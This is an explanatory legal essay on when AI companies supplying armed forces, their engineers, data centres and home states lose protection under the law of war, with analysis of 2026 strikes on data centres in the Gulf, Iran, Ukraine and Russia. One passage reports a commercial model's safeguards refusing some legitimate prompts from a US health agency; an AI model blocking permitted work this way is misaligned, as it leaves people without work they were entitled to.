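# When AI providers serving warring states become participants in armed conflict

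## What the law of war asks about a company

Armed forces now buy much of their artificial intelligence from private companies. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it would put its models on classified systems of the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense. A provider is a company that supplies AI models, or the cloud computing they run on, to customers. When a customer is fighting a war, the enemy has reason to be interested in the provider's staff and buildings, and perhaps in its home country.

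International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, is the body of rules on how the parties to a war may fight it. IHL has no status of "participant company", so there is no single answer to whether a company that sells AI to a state at war, or cuts that state off, becomes a participant and loses its protection. Separate tests apply to the company's employees, who are persons, its data centres and servers, which are objects, and its home country, which is a state. One contract can make a server hall a lawful target while the engineers who wrote the software keep full protection and the home state breaches no duty.

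The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, gives much the same answer in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. Technology companies and their employees start out as civilian, and they can lose protection through what the staff do or through the use a warring party makes of the property. (The ICRC's wording runs companies and employees together as "civilian objects". That must be a slip, since a person is never an object in IHL, and the explanation that follows it keeps the two apart.)

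### Persons, objects and states

Most of the definitions come from the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty known as Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but much of it binds them anyway as customary law, the unwritten rules that come from what states do and accept as law.

A belligerent is a state that is a party to an international armed conflict, meaning a war between states. Combatants are the members of a belligerent's armed forces, except medical staff and chaplains. Under article 43, the armed forces are all the organised forces, groups and units whose command answers to that state. A member's job otherwise makes no difference. The ICRC's casebook explains that an army cook is a combatant, so an army programmer is one too. Combatants have the right to fight. The enemy may attack them on or off duty,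 but if it captures them, it must treat them as prisoners of war and may not try them merely for having fought.

Article 50 defines a civilian as, roughly, anyone who is not a member of the armed forces, and adds that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The enemy may not attack civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". An army programmer and a company engineer may therefore do the same work but have different legal status. The programmer is a target even when asleep, because they belong to the army, while the engineer becomes a target only through their own conduct and only while that conduct lasts.

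An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation would offer a definite military advantage. All other objects are civilian. Ownership doesn't matter, so a private company's server hall can be a military objective, while a government museum may be a civilian object. The test depends on the circumstances at the time, so a building can become a military objective and later stop being one during the same war.

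A neutral state is one that is not a party to the conflict, and a neutral person is a national of such a state. Most of the rules for both in land warfare are in Hague Convention V of 1907. Neutrality depends on nationality, while civilian status depends on whether a person belongs to armed forces, so a person can have one status without the other. A Swiss tourist in a belligerent's capital is both neutral and civilian, but a Swiss citizen who joins the belligerent's army becomes a combatant and loses neutrality.

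Saying that any of these "forfeits" its status is imprecise, because each has something different to lose. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses immunity from deliberate attack while doing so. That civilian does not become a combatant, and so has no right to fight and can face trial for acts that a soldier could commit lawfully. Governments have sometimes called such people "unlawful combatants". The term does not exist in IHL, according to the ICRC's casebook, and whoever detains them still owes them humane treatment and the basic guarantees.

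An object loses its immunity from attack for as long as it meets the test for a military objective. Civilians inside keep their immunity, but a lawful strike may still kill them, because an attacker has to hold back only if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. For a provider, this may be a more realistic danger than employees being targeted themselves, because they can be killed this way without taking part in the fighting.

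A neutral state that fails in its duties exposes itself to claims and countermeasures from the belligerent it has wronged, but that failure alone does not bring it into the war. A neutral person who commits hostile acts against a belligerent can no longer claim neutral status, and the belligerent may treat that person as it would an enemy national who had done the same thing.

### Who started the war

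International humanitarian law (IHL), the rules on how wars are fought, is separate from *jus ad bellum*, the rules on whether a state may go to war. IHL applies equally to all sides, whoever began the fighting and for whatever motive, according to the ICRC's *What is IHL*. The ICRC's casebook gives two reasons for this. People caught in a war need protection whichever government broke the law by starting it, and warring states never agree on which of them did. If protection depended on the answer, each state would deny it to the other side's people.

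The law of war gives a provider's data centre, and the people in it, the same protection from attack whether the provider sells to the invader or to the victim of the invasion. The moral difference between the two sales may be very large, and the law on neutrality may give it some weight, since on one disputed view a neutral state is allowed to favour the victim of aggression.

If the provider's employees work in a country at peace, an enemy who wants to strike them must also justify using force on that country's territory under *jus ad bellum*, the law on resorting to force. Mouratidi, in *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies*, treats this as the foremost question for such employees, ahead of whether they take part in hostilities. An attacker has to satisfy both *jus ad bellum* and the law of war, so striking a server that meets the test for a military objective can still be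 unlawful if the attacker has no right to use force where the server is located.

### Civilians who travel with an army

Article 4A(4) of the *Geneva Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War*, the third of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, covers people who accompany the armed forces without being members of them. Its examples include war correspondents, civilian members of military aircraft crews and supply contractors, the example closest to AI providers. These people need authorisation from the forces they accompany, which must give them an identity card. If the enemy captures them, they are prisoners of war.

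Authorised contractors remain civilians, because Article 50 of Additional Protocol I leaves article 4A(4) out of its list of the categories of prisoner of war whose members are not civilians. The enemy may not target these contractors, but if it captures them it may hold them as it holds soldiers. It must then treat them as it treats soldiers, which means treating them humanely, keeping them away from the combat zone and not requiring them to give more than their name, rank, date of birth and number. Their identity card gives them no right to fight, and it does not protect them from an attack on the headquarters where they work.

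If it is unclear whether a captive who has committed a belligerent act fits one of the Third Geneva Convention's categories of prisoner of war, article 5 gives them the Convention's protection until a competent tribunal decides. This matters for software staff because a captor may well describe their work as belligerent.

The category of persons who accompany the armed forces may cover some AI engineers. The list in article 4A(4) only gives examples, so the absence of software staff from the 1949 text does not rule them out. Mouratidi recounts a loose precedent from the Vietnam War, when IBM reportedly sent 250 employees to Southeast Asia to install and maintain data-processing equipment for the US military. Engineers who work at an army's field headquarters and carry identity cards issued by that army look like the modern equivalent. Colleagues who support the same software from an office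 at home do not accompany the armed forces, so the category does not cover them.

Well-paid foreigners in a war zone may also be called mercenaries, who have no right to prisoner-of-war status under article 47 of Additional Protocol I. But the definition is narrow, and a person must meet all of its conditions. These include being specially recruited to fight, actually taking a direct part in hostilities, and being promised pay far above that of comparable soldiers. An engineer hired by a company to maintain a model does not meet the definition, because the engineer was not recruited to fight.

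### How an army gets a model

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run it. So what a provider can still see, stop or change after a sale depends on where the weights are stored and who runs the computers there.

In the simplest arrangement, the customer sends requests, or prompts, over a network to a model whose weights stay on machines the provider controls. The provider can log the requests and screen them with classifiers, smaller programs that flag forbidden uses. It can also replace the model or close the account. According to the District Court, the protections on commercial Claude include training that steers the model's behaviour, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. Such controls can block a customer's requests even when nobody has decided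 to restrict that customer. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to open up the access the agency needed.

The company that made a model often does not own the machines it runs on. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area from which a cloud company serves many customers, and a model there may answer an army's prompts on hardware that also runs a bank's payments. The cloud company can shut down accounts and machines, while the model company's control over the model, its filters and its updates depends on its arrangement with the cloud company. Because an enemy strike on the military part of a region could also harm its other customers, Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, reporting in 2025 on research by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, advise technology companies to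 keep the assets that militaries use separate from those of civilian customers as far as feasible.

A cloud service can also run inside a classified environment, where the provider's control depends on the contract terms. OpenAI describes its agreement with the Department of War as cloud-only, with no models on edge devices (computers at the point of use, such as those on board a drone). The company runs the "safety stack", the layer of checks around the model, and updates its classifiers itself. It expects this design to let it verify independently that the customer stays within the agreed limits, and it may terminate the contract if the government breaks it.

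A provider has much less control over its model once the customer has its own copy on a closed military network. The best-documented case is Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users that the Department of War has used since March 2025 through Anthropic's partner platforms. A monitoring tool there gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot intervene. The usage policy forbids lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, but the court calls this a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. In an appeal filing that Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026), the company said it has no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed the model. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a court statement by Ramasamy, for Anthropic, that even an update needs the approval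 of the government and its cloud provider. A network closed to the model's maker may therefore still run on a private company's machines.

The provider of a closed copy cannot control the version in use, but it has considerable influence over the one that will replace it. At a July 2026 hearing, which Parloff (2026) followed live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government's lawyer argued that the department needs the latest models, must install each one afresh, and cannot look inside it, so every update gives Anthropic a chance to add an undisclosed restriction. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the same is true of every maker of frontier AI, and that the government had turned to control before delivery only when its theory of control after delivery failed. Both points can be true. The provider's influence over the next version grows as a conflict continues because, as Mouratidi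 notes, a "frozen" model degrades without monitoring and retraining.

Anthropic had reason to play down its control because it was answering a charge that it might sabotage its own product, while OpenAI had reason to emphasize its control because it was assuring the public that its limits would hold. Anthropic's account is better tested, since the court found it undisputed that the company lacks backdoor access, and the government had by then backed away from claiming otherwise. OpenAI's account rests on its own statement and the contract language it chose to publish.

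Any of these arrangements can include forward-deployed engineers, company employees who work beside the customer to configure and run the software. OpenAI's agreement provides for engineers with security clearances and for cleared safety researchers "in the loop". Such staff can restore some of the visibility a provider lost when it handed over a copy. They may see the data and outputs, and sometimes the purpose, and they can change settings, but whether they can stop anything depends largely on the officers around them. They are also the employees most exposed legally. Mouratidi considers them the only group of technology employees who could plausibly be said to participate directly in hostilities, and then only on a broad reading of the rules.

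### Supplying, restricting and modifying access

Within these arrangements a provider can do three things that bear on its position: supply access, restrict it or modify it.

Supplying covers the original sale and everything that keeps the service going afterwards, such as hosting, updates and engineers on site. A rifle maker's part may end at delivery, but an AI provider's usually continues, which is why Mouratidi compares military AI to a service more than to a product. This matters legally because a continuing service involves conduct by identifiable employees during the war itself, when the rules on direct participation apply.

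Restricting means refusing or suspending a customer, or blocking particular users, places or uses. When the customer uses the model over a network, the provider can do this in minutes. If the customer runs a closed copy, the provider can withhold the next version or end the contract, but the installed version keeps working.

Modifying means changing what the customer gets while the service continues. A new classifier that blocks targeting questions removes a capability the army was using, whereas a loosened filter or extra training on military data gives the army a better tool. A provider can also change its terms of service. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Department of War's platforms had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed, among other things, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Changes of this kind are closer to supplying a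 new product than to adjusting an old one.

The boundaries are blurry. A provider that stops sending updates to a closed copy has restricted access, but the customer may experience this as a slow modification. A restriction that hurts one belligerent also helps its enemy, whatever the provider intended. In each case it matters who acted and where. An executive who signs a suspension order in the provider's home country has done something different from an engineer who changes a filter at an army's headquarters, even if users see the same result.

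### Provider P and the war between A and B

Suppose provider P is a corporation of state N, which is at peace. P sells its language model to the army of state A, which is at war with state B. The model runs in a shared cloud region in state H, which is also at peace, and A's army uses 5 per cent of the computing there. Six of P's engineers sit with A's targeting staff, the officers who choose what to strike.

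A and B are belligerents, and A's targeting officers are combatants. N and H are neutral states. N is P's home state, while H hosts the machines that A's army is using. P has no status under IHL. The six engineers are civilians, and also neutral persons if they are nationals of N. If A's army has authorised them to accompany it, they become prisoners of war on capture by B, and the army should have given them identity cards to prove the authorisation. If it has not authorised them, a tribunal may have to determine their status. The data centres in H are civilian objects unless the army's 5 per cent share makes some part of them a military objective. Either way, B would have to justify using force in H.

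P can still do all three things to A's access because the weights remain in the cloud. If P instead gave A a copy of the model to run on a closed network in A's own territory, the six engineers would stay where they are, but the data centres in H would no longer be involved and P could no longer switch the model off.

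## Data centres as military targets

Under article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a data centre is a military objective, and so loses its protection from attack, only if it meets both parts of a test. It must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage. This definition is also customary law, so it binds Iran, Israel and the United States, which are not parties to the protocol. Attacking a data centre that fails either part of the test is unlawful even if nobody is hurt.

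### Use, contribution and advantage

Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, works through both parts of the test for a military objective in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Just Security, July 2026). An object contributes to military action by its nature if it is military in character even when idle, as a fighter aircraft is. A commercial server hall, like a warehouse or a power plant, is not military in character. An object contributes by its location if the site itself matters, like a bridge on a supply route. Neither applies to data centres, so they can contribute only through their use or purpose.

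"Use" means what the object is doing now, and "purpose" means what the enemy intends to do with it later. An attacker need not wait until the enemy army moves in, but needs evidence good enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the army will use the object. The possibility of converting it to military use is not enough. Almost any data centre with suitable chips could run an army's model, so a test based on capacity would make nearly every large one a target.

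Schmitt's example is a July 2026 Ukrainian strike that killed eight employees at two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied components for drones. Schmitt argues that they were civilian objects if they merely stocked ordinary electronics that the Russian army might one day buy, but that their current use contributed to military action if they regularly passed parts on to the army. On this reasoning, a data centre full of unrented chips would be a civilian object.

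Authorities disagree about how close the contribution must be to the fighting. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt in Just Security, compares two positions. Under the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, the contribution need not be "direct" or "proximate", while a study group of the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, requires "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting". Both exclude speculative contributions, and the difference hardly matters for most military computing. A data centre that processes military intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs a military AI system contributes under either standard. One that only stores the personnel files of civilian park rangers does not, even though the rangers work for the US Army Corps of Engineers.

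Because the threshold for a contribution is fairly low, the second part of the test, which requires a definite military advantage, restricts attacks more. "Definite" means concrete and perceptible, though the advantage may come later. The advantage must also be military, so political pressure, financial loss and fear among the population do not count. Schmitt faults the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which judged claims from the war between those two countries, for reasoning that few military advantages are more evident than effective pressure to end a war. Bombing almost anything might push a government towards negotiation, so on that reasoning the word "military" would exclude almost nothing.

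The second part of the test also allows an object to regain its protection. Once an army has moved its work out of a building and there is no reasonable basis for expecting it to return, destroying the building gives the attacker no military advantage.

### Why the contract does not decide

A contract between a cloud company and an army proves neither part of the test. Klonowska and Schmitt state that the building attacked must itself serve the army, or be certain to. A server hall that handles only shops and banks would not become a target just because Amazon sold the US military a great deal of computing. Conversely, a building can qualify as a target even if the army rents its machines through a reseller and the cloud company has no idea who the customer is.

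Common ownership does not justify treating several buildings as a single target. *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*, published by the Lieber Institute, the law of war research institute at the US military academy West Point, contrasts Wildberries' warehouses with an air defence network. Attackers may sometimes assess the parts of such a network together because they share a military function, while the warehouses have only a shareholder in common. A cloud region falls between the two because its data centres work together, with software able to move a customer's work from one to another, but their shared function is commercial. The better view is therefore that an attacker must judge a region building by building, as Schmitt's rule requires for bridges, refineries and all other objects.

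### Objects that sustain the war effort

The United States reads "military action" more broadly than most other states. It counts an object as contributing to military action if the object supports the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". The usual example is oil exported to pay for the war. The United States defends this reading in its Law of War Manual by arguing that an object need not bring immediate tactical gains or contribute to a specific operation.

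Most states and commentators, including Schmitt, reject the US reading. The link between revenue and fighting is too remote, and the same logic would make nearly every productive business in a country at war a target. The military advantage is also uncertain, because lost revenue affects the battlefield only through markets, budgets and procurement decisions, perhaps after the war. Even without the US reading, a refinery that fuels tanks is a military objective because of its use.

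This dispute could matter more for AI providers than for most industries, because a data centre with no military customers may still earn a large share of a country's export income. Such a data centre is civilian on the majority view, but on the US view an enemy could at least argue that it sustains the war. IHL applies equally to both sides, so a government that uses this argument against foreign oil terminals would find it hard to reject when its own cloud industry is the target.

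### The strikes in the Gulf and in Tehran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with drone and missile attacks on targets in neighbouring states. On 1 March, according to Klonowska and Schmitt, Shahed 136 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, causing a devastating fire and power cuts, and the firefighting added to the damage. The Intercept (2026) dates the strikes slightly later, to three days after the bombardment began. Soon afterwards a third Amazon data centre, in Bahrain, was damaged, though the drone may have landed nearby. Klonowska and Schmitt leave open whether it narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, counts all three data centres as targets and calls the attacks the first documented case of an armed force deliberately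 targeting commercial data centres.

People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, among others. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, and urged its customers to back up their data in other regions. Eleven days after the strikes, service in the Emirates was still not back to normal.

An article from Georgia Tech cites a *Financial Times* report that another drone struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April, the day after Iran listed American technology companies as targets. Iranian state media are the only source for a claimed attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April.

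The same article also records that on 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre in Tehran that belonged to the state-run Bank Sepah. Both the date and the attribution come from a single report in *The Jerusalem Post*. State ownership does not make a bank's computers a military objective. The attacker would need to show that the building was supporting military action, for example by processing data for the armed forces, or rely on the war-sustaining view.

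Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards carried out the strikes of 1 March "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's military and intelligence activities, though it is hard to see how bombing the centres would do that. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) notes claims that commercial cloud infrastructure was supporting AI-enabled targeting, in a campaign where AI-assisted systems reportedly helped US forces identify, locate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. These claims would better explain why Iran wanted to destroy computing capacity, but they do not show that any of that computing took place in the Gulf.

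### How Klonowska and Schmitt assess the Gulf strikes

Klonowska and Schmitt first conclude that IHL governed Iran's strikes in the Emirates and Bahrain. Some of the targets were not US bases, so the bombardment began an international armed conflict with each of the two states. They leave aside the separate question of whether Iran had any right to use force there.

Amazon is one of four companies that hold the Pentagon's large cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. It is also the main cloud provider for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which US forces reportedly kept using during the campaign. So some Amazon data centres presumably helped the US war effort, but there is no public evidence that these buildings did.

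US rules on where data may be held make storage in the Gulf unlikely. Contractors must keep government data in the United States unless it is on Defense Department premises or the "appropriate official" allows an exception. The Amazon buildings were not on US bases, so they would have needed an exception, and Klonowska and Schmitt suspect that officials would hesitate to grant one for classified data. They think that if the buildings were used for the war, it was probably for AI processing rather than storage, because armies in fast-moving operations want computers nearby to reduce delay. Other armed forces in the conflict follow their own rules, so the user need not have been the United States.

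The buildings would have met both parts of the test if one of those forces had depended on them for operations in the region. Storing intelligence data there would have been enough, and so would running or updating a military AI system.

The attacker must also know before attacking that the target is military. It is unlawful to strike a target to find out whether it is military, so Iran's attack was unlawful if its stated reason is taken at face value. Klonowska and Schmitt think it more likely that Iran struck because the United States or others might have been using the buildings. The rule on doubt would then apply. On the prevailing view, an attacker who is unsure must treat the object as civilian. Under the Law of War Manual, commanders must likewise presume that an object is protected unless the available information shows otherwise.

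Commanders are never entirely certain about a target. How much doubt an attacker may tolerate depends on the target's value, the likelihood of success, and the harm to civilians if the information is wrong. That harm is a major consideration for a public cloud, because a mistaken strike cuts off thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the war.

Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the strikes broke the law if the buildings had no military use at the time, unless it was almost certain that they would acquire one. If the buildings did have a military use, there is too little public evidence to judge whether the strikes complied with the remaining rules. This seems right, but it leaves outsiders dependent on evidence that may never come out, since they cannot expect an army to publish the location of its servers.

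In their analysis, an AI company's data centre must be in current military use, or firmly planned for it, to be a lawful target. Having once trained a model that an army now uses is not enough, because bombing the data centre would do nothing to the copies of the model's weights already in the field.

The harder case is a building where a company is training its next model, which the army will receive along with millions of other customers. The military demand is real, since the government's lawyer in the Anthropic case said that the Department of War needs the latest models. An arms factory is a military objective because of what it will deliver, but a general-purpose model is more like a truck than a missile, and its training might have gone ahead unchanged without a military buyer. Under the "proximate nexus" standard, the training probably isn't an effective contribution to military action.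 An attack would be easier to justify under the looser American wording, and much easier under either standard if the company were training a version specially for the army.

### Russia and Ukraine

By the autumn of 2026 both sides in the war in Ukraine were attacking data centres in each other's territory. Russia usually gave a military reason. Sputnik's *Russia Hits DataGroup Data Center in Kiev Providing Ukraine Intel* (2026), from Russian state media, reports the defence ministry's claim that a DataGroup centre in Kyiv, which Russian forces hit on 25 September, processed and transmitted intelligence data for Ukraine's armed forces. Two days later the ministry announced strikes on data centres belonging to Omega Telecom and the mobile operator Kyivstar. Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) quotes the ministry's claim to have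 forced Ukrainian soldiers into a "digital detox" by cutting off their internet. Kazakov's *ВС РФ ударили по центрам обработки данных* (2026), on the Russian state site Vesti, adds that Omega Telecom supposedly supplied the Ukrainian army with servers for large volumes of data.

The ministry's reasons then became vaguer. Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026) reports that on 30 September the ministry described the De Novo centre in Kyiv as a main exchange point for internet traffic "in the interests of" Ukraine's forces. According to Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026), the ministry claimed only that four more centres served the armed forces' interests.

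Processing intelligence or carrying an army's communications would be an effective contribution to military action, but the ministry's word is the only evidence that the data centres did either. Saying that a building is used "in the interests of" an army does not identify a use that anyone could check, and the phrase could also describe a bank that pays soldiers' wages. It also does not establish whether an attack is proportionate. When Russian forces hit a Cosmonova centre on 26 September, the company had to shut it down and several television channels lost their broadcasts, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026).

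On 8 October Ukraine struck back at Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, with a drone attack that set fire to its data centre at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, and shut it down without injuring anyone. The site housed two of the company's supercomputers (Meduza, *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers*, 2026). Drones also hit a Yandex site in the Kaluga region, and another near Vladimir went offline on 11 October. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, calls the attacks a new phase in a campaign against infrastructure vital to Russia's biggest businesses.

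On the day of the Sasovo strike, Zelensky explained it by saying, "We always respond in kind," and that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres (Hyatt, 2026, *'We always respond in kind'*). This fails as a legal justification because Article 52(1) of Additional Protocol I, to which both Russia and Ukraine are parties, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. A Yandex building can become a military objective only through its own use or purpose, however many civilian data centres Russia attacks.

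Ukraine might have had evidence of military use and chosen not to publish it. But the supercomputers show capacity, not military use, and damage to the Russian economy is at best a war-sustaining argument. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) suggests a larger aim of weakening Russia's AI sector. The same is true of that aim, because the law requires the particular building to be a military objective.

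*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four legal questions raised by the two campaigns, along with both sides' justifications. Koleda (2026), in *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России*, reports Milanovic and Schmitt's view that Ukraine's strikes may breach IHL because Kyiv has not shown that the Russian sites were in military use. Koleda writes for ANNA News, a partisan Russian outlet, and her headline omits the "may" and mentions only Ukraine. The point nonetheless follows from the rules above, and it applies equally to Russia's vaguer claims.

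### Buildings that serve soldiers and civilians

A dual-use object serves both military and civilian users. The term has no legal force, because the law classifies objects only as civilian objects or military objectives. The amount of civilian use does not affect this classification. A power plant that feeds a command post contributes to military action even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes. By the same reasoning, a server hall could qualify as a military objective even if only one of its thousands of customers is military.

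It is less obvious what counts as one object. In a fuel depot where only some tanks hold military fuel, only those tanks are military objectives. If a single warehouse has military goods in one corner, the majority view treats the whole structure as the objective. Schmitt holds the minority view that the rest stays civilian if the attacker can identify and strike only the military part. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* takes this idea further for data centres, calling for separate assessments of the building and its support systems, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications. Klonowska and Schmitt take a more practical view, that the building and servers make up one military objective because the servers are probably fixed to the building and networked together.

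Even when a building is a military objective, proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, still limits an attack on it. The rule on precautions also requires feasible steps to avoid or reduce that harm, such as choosing a different weapon, time or target. States disagree about whether these rules protect the civilian parts of a shared building. The United States and Israel hold that if an attacker cannot strike only part of an object, the whole object is a military objective and damage to its civilian parts does not count. The ICRC holds that the attacker must count that damage. Klonowska and Schmitt call the ICRC's view widely accepted.

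| Expected harm | United States and Israel | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in military use | No weight | No weight |
| Purely civilian servers in the same building | No weight | Counts, if the attacker could identify them |
| People inside, and people or civilian buildings nearby | Counts | Counts |
| Foreseeable death or injury from lost services | Counts | Counts |
| Inconvenience | No weight | No weight |

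The whole-building view is consistent, since it treats a building as either a military objective or not. For a barracks with a shop inside, it takes little protection away from civilians. But a data centre holds so few people that nearly everything civilians stand to lose there is equipment, data and service. Leaving the civilian servers out of the proportionality assessment therefore excludes most of the expected civilian harm.

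But the ICRC's view may protect less than it seems to. Cloud companies usually separate customers by software, and Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, notes that the separated data may still sit on the same physical machines. If an army and a hospital use the same server, that server is no longer purely civilian, and an attacker can argue that damage to it does not count as civilian harm under either view.

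The other uncertainty is harm outside the building. After the Yandex strikes, outages reached taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026) by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and Oxford. A failed glucose monitor can injure a diabetic, and on both views an attacker who could foresee that injury has to count it. Losing a payment system causes no physical harm but is more serious than missing a taxi, and lawyers have not settled whether such a loss of function ever counts. Harm is also difficult to foresee because cloud companies seldom disclose which services run in which building. Organisations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova also appear to use Yandex's mail and domain name services, according to DIESL's data.

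### What backups do to the military advantage

Cloud companies copy data to several sites so that losing one does not interrupt the service. This bears on the second part of the test, because destroying one copy of an army's files gains the attacker little if others survive. Klonowska and Schmitt hold that the advantage is still definite, though smaller, and that its size matters when the attacker weighs it against civilian harm.

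This looks too generous to the attacker when the army's work moves to another site within minutes and the army notices nothing, because the advantage is then hard to call concrete and perceptible. After the strike of 25 September, DataGroup said that all its services continued from backup sites. Even if the Russian ministry was right about the intelligence data, the strike damaged an office building in Kyiv for no evident military gain, unless the move to backup sites caused some delay or loss.

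Computing power is harder to replace than data. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that after the Sasovo strike Yandex moved its customers' work to other sites but warned that they might be unable to create new cloud resources. It also reports that the network's connectivity fell to about 70 per cent of normal. Losing one building may hardly affect an army that only stores files in a cloud region, but an army that runs large models on scarce chips may lose capacity for weeks. Attacks on AI computing will therefore pass the second part of the test more easily than attacks on storage.

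Where a country keeps its computing affects both the military advantage of striking a data centre and the harm to civilians. DIESL found that Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while sanctions and Russia's policy of digital sovereignty concentrated Russian systems at home. Striking a Russian data centre may therefore bring a greater advantage if the building has a military use, but it is also likely to do more harm to civilians.

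### Data and model weights as objects

An attacker can also destroy a data centre's data and leave the building standing. Ukrainian hackers wiped the data in a Russian data centre with military ties, according to Georgia Tech's article. It is unsettled whether IHL treats this as an attack on an object. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, does not define "object", as Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* notes. Additional Protocol I defines civilian objects only as everything that is not a military objective, which does not show whether something intangible can be an object. *Military objectives*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, attributes the difficulty to rules written with physical operations in mind. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* applies the question to military datasets, essential civilian datasets and propaganda.

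If data is an object, civilian data has the full protection of a civilian object, and an attacker must count its loss when assessing proportionality. Otherwise, deleting a city's tax records does not violate the ban on attacking civilian objects, and only the physical consequences could count in that assessment.

Model weights are data, so it is also unsettled whether they count as objects. If they do, a copy that an army is using is a military objective, and the enemy may lawfully delete it. A copy that serves both an army and a million students would then be a dual-use object, and the two views on civilian parts would apply to it. If weights are not objects, the enemy may lawfully delete any copy, including civilian ones, as long as nobody is physically harmed. In either case, the provider would normally have other copies, so an enemy who wants to deprive an army of a model for long has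 to target the chips or the network.

### The defender's duty to keep military computing apart

A party to a conflict that uses a shared data centre must also take all feasible precautions to protect the civilians and civilian objects under its control from the effects of attacks. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, applies this duty to computing, where it means separating or otherwise shielding civilian data and systems.

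Klonowska and Schmitt describe three ways an army can reduce the risk that its use of data centres poses to civilians. It can stay out of civilian data centres altogether. South Korea has its own defence data centre, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. If an army needs a commercial cloud, it can use physically separate facilities, such as the self-contained modules that Amazon builds for the US Department of Defense. If that is impossible, it can avoid buildings that hold critical civilian data, such as health or banking records. Software barriers between customers are no substitute for these measures because they do not protect against fire.

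The word "feasible" leaves room for military needs. Israel argues that large technology companies give it capabilities it could not get from state data centres alone, and an army that accepts this reasoning will call separation infeasible where AI is most useful. Timing is also a problem, because nobody can move a data centre once missiles are in the air. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt 2026) therefore emphasises peacetime, when decisions about where to build data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks that civilians later face.

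A cloud company is not itself a party to the conflict and does not owe the duty to separate military objectives from civilian objects, but it decides how its data centres are laid out. It can offer armies separate buildings, which its civilian customers have good reason to want.

### The cloud region in H

In the example, the army of state A runs provider P's model in a shared cloud region in state H and uses 5 per cent of the computing there. State B wants to stop the army from using the model. Whether B may use force in H is a separate question, but if B did strike H, an armed conflict between B and H would begin and IHL would govern the attack.

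The region is not one object, so the army's 5 per cent share of it does not determine the status of any building. Suppose the region consists of four equal buildings and all of the army's work runs in one of them, taking up 20 per cent of that building. That building is a military objective if its loss would really hinder A. The other three are civilian, despite P's contract with A.

On the American and Israeli view, B may then disregard the 80 per cent of the servers that work for civilians. It must still count the staff on shift, the neighbouring buildings and any foreseeable injuries, for instance if a hospital in H depends on the building. If B attacks at night, when only a handful of technicians are inside, and no hospital depends on the building, the attack may well be lawful. On the ICRC's view, B must weigh the civilian servers too. It must also consider narrower means, such as a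 cyber operation against A's accounts. Weighing the civilian servers does not automatically make the attack unlawful, since the share of servers used by civilians does not determine whether the harm is "excessive". If A's army chooses its targets with the help of that model, the military advantage to B is large and may outweigh a good deal of damage.

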